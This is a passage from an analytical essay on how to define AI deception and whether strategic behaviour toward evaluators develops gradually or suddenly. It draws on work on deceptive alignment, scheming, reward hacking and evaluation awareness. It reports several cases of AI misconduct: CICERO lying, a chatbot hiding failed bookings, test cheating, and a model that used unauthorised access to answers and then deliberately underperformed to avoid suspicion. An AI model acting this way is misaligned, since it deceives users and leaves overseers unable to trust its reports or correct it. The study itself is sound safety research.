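Ward and others had already used this idea in 2023 to define deception in causal games, which are diagrams of who observes what and whose choices affect whose payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give the conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim φ if:

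1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and the target can't see which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack and, separately, 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target would attack only if it saw a retreat.

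A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen a strong opponent, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't count as believing this, because it would defend either way. It also acts with intention, because it defends when weak in order to prevent an attack. Always defending earns 2.9 points on average, while an honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8, but the honest policy would earn 3 if the target were certain not to attack.

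The first condition concerns the target's *decision*, whereas the traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. A chatbot that aims only to get a thumbs-up could therefore meet the causal-game definition of deception but not the traditional one.

Researchers can't directly observe a language model's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues also propose a purely behavioural test, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the model's behaviour changes. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended chewing an aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get help to the user. But the test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4."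 The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would imply that it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

### Misleading signals that pay

Fireflies presumably have no intentions about anyone's beliefs, yet females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential account of it in 2010 that also covers bacteria. Skyrms measures the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as

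I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q given m) / P(q)]

which is negative if the message makes q less probable. A message is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It is deceptive if, in addition, the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with an imaginary species that has three equally common types of female. A female signals her type, and the male then chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

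| Type of female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that land-dwelling and amphibious females each signal that they are the other type two-ninths of the time, while aquatic females always signal truthfully. An amphibious female signals that she is a land-dweller. The male gave each type a probability of 1/3 before the signal, and now gives 7/9 to land-dwelling, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. His probability for her real type has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9, so the signal carries log₂(2/3), or about −0.58 bits, of information about it. He can now expect 8 points on the beach, 7.8 on land and 2.2 in the water, so he picks the beach. She gets 10 points instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

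Fallis and Lewis accept that this is deception but think Skyrms's definition of "misleading" is too broad. If a ball is under one of three cups and you find one cup empty, the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have learned something. They would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

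This correction has an awkward result for the firefly. Once the mimicry is well established, a flash makes both a mate and a predator more likely but leaves the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. It rules out only the possibility that no female is there. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that the flash no longer deceives, though it did when the mimicry was new. The same reasoning is easier to accept for a chatbot. If everybody knew that it praised every poem, a poet would learn nothing from its praise, and the praise would not mislead anyone.

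### What the signal is for

In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) still count the firefly's false flash as deceptive because of why the flash exists. On their account, something is deceptive if it misinforms somebody or keeps information from them, and doing so is its function. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because of the pumping. The false flash exists because it made males mistake a predator for a mate. A monkey that gives an alarm call after mistaking a shadow for a leopard also misinforms its neighbours, but such calls exist because they usually warn of real predators, so the monkey has made an error rather than deceived anyone.

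Functions can also come from human intentions, so the definition covers a politician's denial as well as a deceptive firefly. It doesn't require anyone to gain or lose, so it includes white lies that leave the teller somewhat worse off.

Approval training is a kind of selection, so the definition applies fairly naturally to language models. An answer's function is the effect that earned the reward. If raters approved of an answer because it misled them, its function was to mislead. Otherwise, any false belief it caused was a side effect, like the heart's thumping.

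### Definitions written for AI

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. This definition, the best known in AI safety, sets aside questions about the model's mind. The test is whether we would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human. One example is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. After ten minutes offline, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues also count sycophancy as deception.

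It is hard to define deception without referring to the model's beliefs. Another survey called *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also offers a functional definition that avoids intention, but one of its conditions is that the receiver's belief must differ from the sender's. The receiver's belief may even be true, so applying the definition still requires finding out what the model believes.

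Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask a model what it believes and then put it under pressure to say something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories, one of which checks whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it has already told. Larger models knew more of the answers but were no more honest about them, so accuracy and honesty need to be measured separately. Contradicting a stated belief is still not quite deception, because the test doesn't show whether anyone was misled or whether the model meant to mislead them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

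### Verdicts on four cases

The table applies six definitions to four cases from earlier sections. In the first, a model agrees with a user's false view. In the second, hurried judges approved wrong answers and programs. In the third, a simulated service learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful plans. In the fourth, Claude followed a reward rule and gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. "Unproven" means the verdict depends on something no experiment has established.

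| Definition | What the verdict turns on | False view | Hurried judges | Vulnerable users | Reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Whether the model aims at a belief it thinks false | Unproven | Probably not | Unproven | No |
| Causal game | Whether it aims at the evaluator's decision without believing the claim | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | No |
| Skyrms | Whether the evaluator ends up further from the truth and the model gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
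| Function | Why training rewarded the answer | Depends on the raters | Arguments perhaps, tangled code no | Probably not | No |
| Behavioural | Whether false beliefs form a pattern that serves something other than truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contradicts own belief | What the model says without pressure | Often | Mostly not | Probably | Nothing to test |

The two definitions classify the *Titanic* case differently because the user's false belief may play no part in earning approval. Suppose the model aims to please, and the user dislikes corrections. Even if the user were certain to go on believing in 1913 regardless, a correction would still annoy them, so the model would still avoid it. The false belief is then like Alice's car, and the traditional definition doesn't count the answer as deception. The causal-game definition does, provided the model registers 1912, because it requires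 only that the model aim at the user's approval. Telling the model that the user has already submitted a final rating could test whether it has that aim. If the model then corrected the date, it had probably been seeking a good rating, although, as with the explosives, the extra sentence might change its answer for some other reason.

The chatbot that concealed failed bookings is a much clearer case of deception than the one that encouraged drug use, although training on simulated approval produced both. Users of the booking service were satisfied because they thought they had a booking, so the function of the lie was to mislead them. If the chatbot's written plan to hide the error really guided its answer, the lie also meets the traditional definition of deception. The therapy chatbot could earn approval without misleading anyone, so any false belief about the drug was a by-product, however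 dangerous.

The question-answering model that faced the hurried judges usually couldn't see enough of the passage to know the right answer, so it was in the same position as Michael at the bridge. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception. Carson's revision and the causal game both would, but only if the model intended to win approval, and training may simply have reinforced persuasive arguments without any such intention. The function of those arguments could still be to mislead, since one of the reward models had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. The tangled code can't have that function, because confusing a reader earned no reward. Skyrms's definition also has to be loosened somewhat to cover this case, because the model gained nothing from the judges' own verdicts.

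None of the definitions in the table counts the even number given under the reward rule as deception, because it leaves nobody with a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition does count it, because the user never learns that a scoring rule affected the answer and so lacks a true belief about it. That definition would also make every answer shaped by a system prompt the user can't see deceptive, which is a good reason to agree with Mahon that leaving someone ignorant isn't deceiving them.

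### Too much or too little

Park and colleagues' definition is also too broad. They count imitating text as an outcome other than truth, so a model that repeats a popular myth because the myth was common in its training data would count as deceptive. But repeating a myth this way resembles Steffi's mistake more than CICERO's excuse. Since developers train language models for many things besides truth, almost any regular error could qualify. Artiga and Paternotte's functional account is stricter and excludes the myth, because the model didn't acquire it for its power to mislead. But applying their account requires knowing the history of the training, which outsiders seldom know.

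Definitions based on intent have the opposite fault, since they can leave out a great deal of harmful behaviour. A therapy chatbot that endorses methamphetamine out of habit does the same damage as one that plans to. The law doesn't always excuse people in Bob's position either, because it also recognises "indirect intent", which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone sets out to do. If a definition included indirect intent, a model that foresaw the user's mistake and went ahead would count as deceptive, but we would still have to show that the model foresaw it.

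The complaint that intentions are unobservable is weaker, because Ward and colleagues' test needs no access to the network. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the causal-game definition "functional" for this reason. However, the test is too broad. Ward and colleagues concede that it could ascribe intent to any system that adapts its behaviour when the outcome is fixed, and they regard it as most appropriate for systems that we can model well as rational agents.

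### Dennett's proposal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when talk of intentions is appropriate. We take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and predict that it will act on them. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Dennett applied this stance to people, animals and machines wherever it gives the best predictions and explanations.

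*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gives an example of what the proposal can rule out. A machine fills in two blanks in a sentence by tossing coins, and a quarter of the time the sentence says that it will trade on insider information and will not admit this to the user. This sounds like an admission of deceit, but attributing a wish to deceive wouldn't help anyone predict the machine's next sentence. The habit triggered by "I remember that" is a less simple case. Saying that the model wants approval predicts its behaviour in most chats but not in the encyclopaedia test described earlier, while a description of the habit predicts both. Attributing aims predicts behaviour much better for the late o3 checkpoint, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about its grader.

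Researchers disagree about whether successfully predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing intentions to it shows that the intentions are real. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency as at least good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent. Park and colleagues argue similarly that if we can't explain a system's behaviour without beliefs and goals, we have good reason to think they exist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that treating a system as an agent is only a strategy and implies nothing about its real nature.

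*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that language models can't acquire concepts from their training data, and so can't have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If this is right, no language model has ever deceived anyone intentionally. But the booking chatbot's customers would still be mistaken, and the argument doesn't affect the functional definitions. Park and colleagues make the same point about the view that chatbots only play roles, noting that a model can learn to adopt a deceptive role.

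*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's approach but raises a more practical objection, that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it may read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a model answers 1912 when asked neutrally but agrees to 1913 under pressure, it may be lying, or the prompt may have changed what it treats as true. Tests like MASK have to assume that the belief stayed the same. Evidence from activations, such as Pandey's, can help check that assumption.

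### Blame, risk and measurement

The choice of definition matters most for blame, since we usually judge a person who misleads on purpose more harshly than one who makes a mistake. But the people most open to blame for a chatbot's answers are its developers, who have intentions even if the model has none. If a company knows that its model confirms users' false beliefs and leaves it that way because this keeps users coming back, the company's conduct may fit Chisholm and Feehan's category of letting a mistake stand.

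When the concern is risk, Park and colleagues are right that arguments about definitions offer little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs. To protect users, a regulator can start from those beliefs and the harm they do. But judging whether a test will catch the problem requires the regulator to consider intention, or something very like it, because a strategic model may behave well only when it predicts that it will be checked.

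Researchers who measure deception have to choose whether to measure the listener's belief, the model's belief or the link between them. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called "belief misalignment", which matched people's judgements of deception better than four earlier measures did. It is therefore a good guide to what people call deceptive, but people judging a conversation can't see why the model said what it did. In the *Titanic* case, a full measurement would check whether the user still thinks the year was 1913, whether the model gives 1912 to a neutral questioner, and whether its answer changes when it can't affect the rating. A model could fail the first two checks out of habit alone.

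## Gradual and sudden routes to strategic behaviour toward evaluators

A model that leaves the incorrect "1913" uncorrected out of habit might do so on purpose after more training. To catch this change, developers need to know whether it would be gradual. If strategic behaviour develops from habit in small steps, they can measure it while it is still weak and clumsy, but if it appears all at once, the results of the last test before the change will look like all the earlier ones.

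### Understanding as a threshold

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the best-known argument for a threshold. The argument concerns "deceptive alignment", in which a model with its own goal pretends to share its trainers' objective so that training will leave that goal alone. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model has no reason to pretend unless three conditions hold: its goal extends beyond the next weight update, it knows roughly what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

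In their example, a robot moves around a small grid for five episodes, and only the first two are training. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. If it goes to B during training, an update makes it prefer A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in the other three.

Extending the example slightly shows how a gradual gain in knowledge could flip the robot's choice. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability q that going to B in training would get it modified, and otherwise expects to be able to visit B all five times. Going straight to B then gives 5 − 4q visits on average, while pretending gives 3, so the robot should go to B if q is below one half and pretend if q is above it. As q rose from 49% to 51%, the robot would switch from open disobedience to perfect obedience, and its trainers would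 probably think they had succeeded.

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model called Alex, which learns from human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex has a high degree of "situational awareness", in that it understands that it is being trained, how the training works and how its trainers think. Cotra argues that Alex would "play the training game" by doing whatever looks best to its evaluators, including deceiving them where their judgement is poor.

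This would change how Alex responds to correction. If developers replace careless raters with thoughtful ones, a habit that relied on carelessness would no longer be rewarded and should fade, but Alex would look for the mistakes that thoughtful raters make. Honesty could at best get as much reward as this strategy, and only if Alex never encountered a training situation in which it could see that dishonesty would get more.

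*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) similarly argues that a test can stop revealing a model's goal once the model understands its training. Suppose a model trained to collect gold coins in short episodes acquires the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Before it understands its training, developers can test for this goal by offering it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. Once it understands, it may turn the offer down because it knows that developers would modify it if it accepted.

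These arguments mostly concern models with long-term aims, but a model doesn't need such aims to manipulate a rater. The booking chatbot that hid failed bookings could earn its rating within a single conversation. To do so strategically, it would have to predict what the customer would believe and how they would react, but it wouldn't need to care what happened to it after training. If there is a threshold for manipulating raters, a model should reach it before the threshold for deceptive alignment.

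### Strategy assembled from habits

Even these writers accept that understanding can develop gradually. Carlsmith notes that situational awareness comes in degrees, and credits Cotra with discussing this. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can learn what training selects for piece by piece, because each piece of information raises its score a little. The disagreement is over whether behaviour changes as smoothly.

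The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a gradual route in which a model first exploits a weakness in one task, then learns a more general way to pursue whatever its evaluator can be made to reward. In some cases, the model also comes to take the evaluator itself into account.

In the *Titanic* example, a model might begin by accepting any date that follows "I remember that". Training on more varied prompts would reward it for also responding to "I'm fairly sure", and later to a confident tone. A single internal variable for how attached the user is to a claim would cover all of these. Training might then link this variable to signs that the user has an encyclopaedia open, because accepting the wrong date from such a user loses approval. Each addition helps with prompts that the earlier ones didn't cover. Eventually the model's answers would depend on what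 the user believes and can check, although no single update would have made it strategic.

Training makes tiny changes, so this gradual route works only if each one improves the reward. Carlsmith sees this as a serious difficulty for the idea that training could give a model long-term goals *because* they would lead it to play the training game. If someone mostly wants to spend time with family, it is hard to imagine a tiny change to their brain that would make them care chiefly about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the idea out, since people have had similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes and been wrong. The intermediate steps are easier to find for tailoring answers to raters, because even a crude guess about the user can improve the score.

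Small training steps can still lead to a sudden change. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some components of a network are useful only in combination with others, so training tends to develop the less dependent ones first. Predicting how a user will react to a correction is of little use until the model represents what the user believes, but may become useful as soon as it does.

Carlsmith also describes a way to combine the two views. A model might start with local heuristics and competing impulses, then reflect on what it "really wants" and settle on one coherent goal. Some people do this when they take up moral philosophy, but Carlsmith doubts that they are a good guide to AI, because many people do difficult work well without ever organising their goals this way.

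### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score results, as in Kosinski's all-or-nothing false-belief tests. Suppose a manipulation works only if the model completes ten steps, such as working out what the user believes, choosing which facts to leave out and keeping the story consistent. If the model succeeds at each step independently with probability p, the whole manipulation succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

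| Success at each step | Average number of failed steps | Success of the whole manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a manipulation takes ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole from 11% to 60%. Someone who recorded only complete manipulations would see a rare event become common, even though a count of failed steps would show steady progress.

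*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this reasoning to question "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. The larger GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when every digit of a sum had to be right, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by how far each answer was from the correct one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

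They also found that small models which seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance when tested on enough questions. Manipulation could likewise seem absent until a model is tested enough times. A developer who ran 200 trials on the model in the table's first row would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

Critics doubt that the smooth measures track the relevant ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the distance between two strings of digits shows whether an answer looks like the correct one, which is a poor guide to arithmetic skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. If correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option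 A gets a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always divides its confidence equally gets 0.75, a lower and therefore better score, though neither has learned anything about the questions.

For the person being manipulated, the all-or-nothing score matters most, because a lie with one obvious flaw may fail completely. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't make a jump from 11% to 60% less dangerous, but it is useful because developers who measured the separate steps might have seen the jump coming.

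The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the words or digits in an answer are not, though their approximation still fits the general pattern. If all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the overall success rate would rise only from 80% to 95%. Real manipulation probably falls between these cases, and a model that can notice and correct a mistake would do better than the figures in the table.

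### A gradual cause with a sudden effect

A gradual change in training can also cause a real switch in the best strategy. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that habits win approval on 90% of familiar tasks and 50% of new ones, while modelling the grader wins approval on 85% of both. If a share n of the tasks is new, habits earn

0.9(1 − n) + 0.5n = 0.9 − 0.4n

Modelling the grader gets approval 85% of the time whatever the share of new tasks, n, so it does better than habits once n exceeds 0.125, or one task in eight. Habits get approval 85.2% of the time with 12% new tasks and 84.8% with 13%. If training always found the better of the two strategies, this small change in the tasks would replace habits with modelling the grader. The approval rate would hardly change, because both strategies get 85% approval when n is 0.125, so a developer who watched only approval would miss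 the switch.

A model that could use habits on familiar tasks and model the grader on new ones would do better than a model using either method alone. With one new task in eight, it would win approval about 89% of the time. Grader modelling would then raise approval as soon as there were any new tasks, and its use could grow in proportion to their number. There would again be a threshold if maintaining both methods reduced approval. With a reduction of 2 points, adding grader modelling to the habits would be worthwhile only when more than about 6% of tasks were new.

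Hubinger and colleagues offer a more general model of this trade-off. Training has a fixed amount of effort P to spend. It can spend it on tuning responses to each of N kinds of task separately, or on an ability x to work out a good response on the spot, which costs f(x) to build but helps with every task. The best x maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the tuning is spread more thinly and the general ability becomes more worthwhile. Whether the change is gradual depends on f, a point the researchers don't explore. If each extra unit of ability uses more of the training budget than the last, the best x is the point where another unit would use N, so it rises steadily with N. If every unit uses the same amount k, training should build none of the ability while N is below k, and as much as the budget allows once N is above k. The argument therefore supports either a gradual or a sudden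 change, depending on f, which nobody has measured for modelling a grader.

Both calculations also assume that training finds the best strategy, which it may not. If a partial model of the grader did worse than the habits it replaced, training could keep reinforcing those habits long after a complete model would have done better. The switch might then happen late and quickly, if at all.

### What training runs show

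Researchers have rarely measured a training run often enough to tell a gradual change from a sudden one. Reward-seeking rose across OpenAI's o3 run, but Højmark and colleagues tested only four checkpoints. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites Anthropic's report that, as training went on, Opus 4.5 more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic later found a similar rise in Claude's awareness of graders on some coding tasks.

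There is better evidence that a narrow shortcut can spread to other behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed models from OpenAI's o3-mini family through reinforcement learning. Deception about tools increased during training in a model that learned to cheat on programming tests but decreased in the baseline model, so the cheating is a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general. Højmark and colleagues' finding that models trained to edit tests also became more sensitive to a grader's taste in coding style supports the same conclusion. But learning to cheat could make a model less honest in general without improving its understanding of the evaluator.

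Olmo 3, a family of open models, can be studied more closely because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used these checkpoints to study whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one referring to a real user and the other to an evaluation. They then checked whether the probe could distinguish real chats from questions in MASK, the honesty benchmark.

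The probe already worked on the base models, which had only learned to predict text. It worked better after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and its performance changed little after that. The probe may partly detect the differences in topic and style between real chats and benchmark questions, although the researchers built it from matched prompts.

They also had GPT-5.4 judge how often the models' answers to MASK prompts showed awareness of a test, using 3,000 answers at each stage. The third stage in the table, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

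| Latest stage of training | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Direct preference optimization | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

After the first stage, nearly all of these cases were weak or ambiguous. The judge put at most 0.4% of answers in its highest category, strategic adaptation to the test, and the rate was highest in the 32B base model. Only about a dozen answers fell in this category, but they show no sign that strategic adaptation grew with training.

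Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured several checkpoints within each training stage except preference optimization, for which the developers released only one. They counted how often the model, given 444 harmful requests, considered in its chain of thought that the request might be a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of text prediction. It rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference optimization, and then rose about one and a half times during reinforcement learning. This last rise was uneven but didn't happen in a single jump.

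Much of the earlier change seems to come from imitation. On safety prompts, 21% of the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, which came from DeepSeek R1, mentioned a possible test, compared with only 8% of the preferred answers in the next stage. A model that copied its examples would mention tests more often after the first stage and less often after the second, without learning anything new about evaluators. Reinforcement learning has no sample answers to copy, so its effect is more interesting, but the developers haven't released the outputs that would help explain it.

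### What is represented, what drives behaviour and what is concealed

Three things can change at different speeds: how much information a model has about being evaluated, how much that information influences its behaviour, and how readily it reveals that information. In Olmo 3, the information came first. The models learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use through text prediction alone, and fine-tuning sharpened the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness increases regularly with model size across several families, which also suggests that this component of strategic behaviour develops gradually.

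The representation's influence can continue to change after the representation itself has settled. The probe's direction was almost identical in the last three stages, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered the 7B model towards the evaluation side, its talk of being tested increased by more at each successive stage. In the 32B model, the effect was largest at the start, shrank after fine-tuning and partly recovered in the reasoning model, although they summarise their results as showing growth in general.

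Talking about a test is also different from acting on it. Bharadwaj and Kirk came closer to measuring action by comparing answers that mentioned a test with answers to the same harmful request that didn't. A model that games safety tests should refuse more often when it suspects one. The difference in refusals broadly increased during reinforcement learning, but it varied so much between checkpoints that a threshold would be hard to find even if there were one.

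A model can reveal less while the underlying information stays the same. In the 7B model, preference optimization cut written signs of test awareness from 3.7% to 2.5% of answers, but the probe's direction barely changed. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning might have concluded that the model had become less aware of tests. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything on purpose, since its training examples had given it fewer of these signs to imitate.

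Deliberate concealment would require the model to withhold something because it predicted how an observer would react. The threshold view is most concerning here, because Hubinger and colleagues expect the harm from a deceptively aligned model to become visible only when it stops pretending. Cotra adds that punishing a failed attempt to seize control could teach a model to be more patient. In either case, observers could see a sudden change after a long, gradual one.

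Concealment can also be partial. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its access from anyone who looked at the score, but it had stated its reason where a monitor could read it. If further training removed such statements without changing the behaviour, the model would seem to have suddenly improved.
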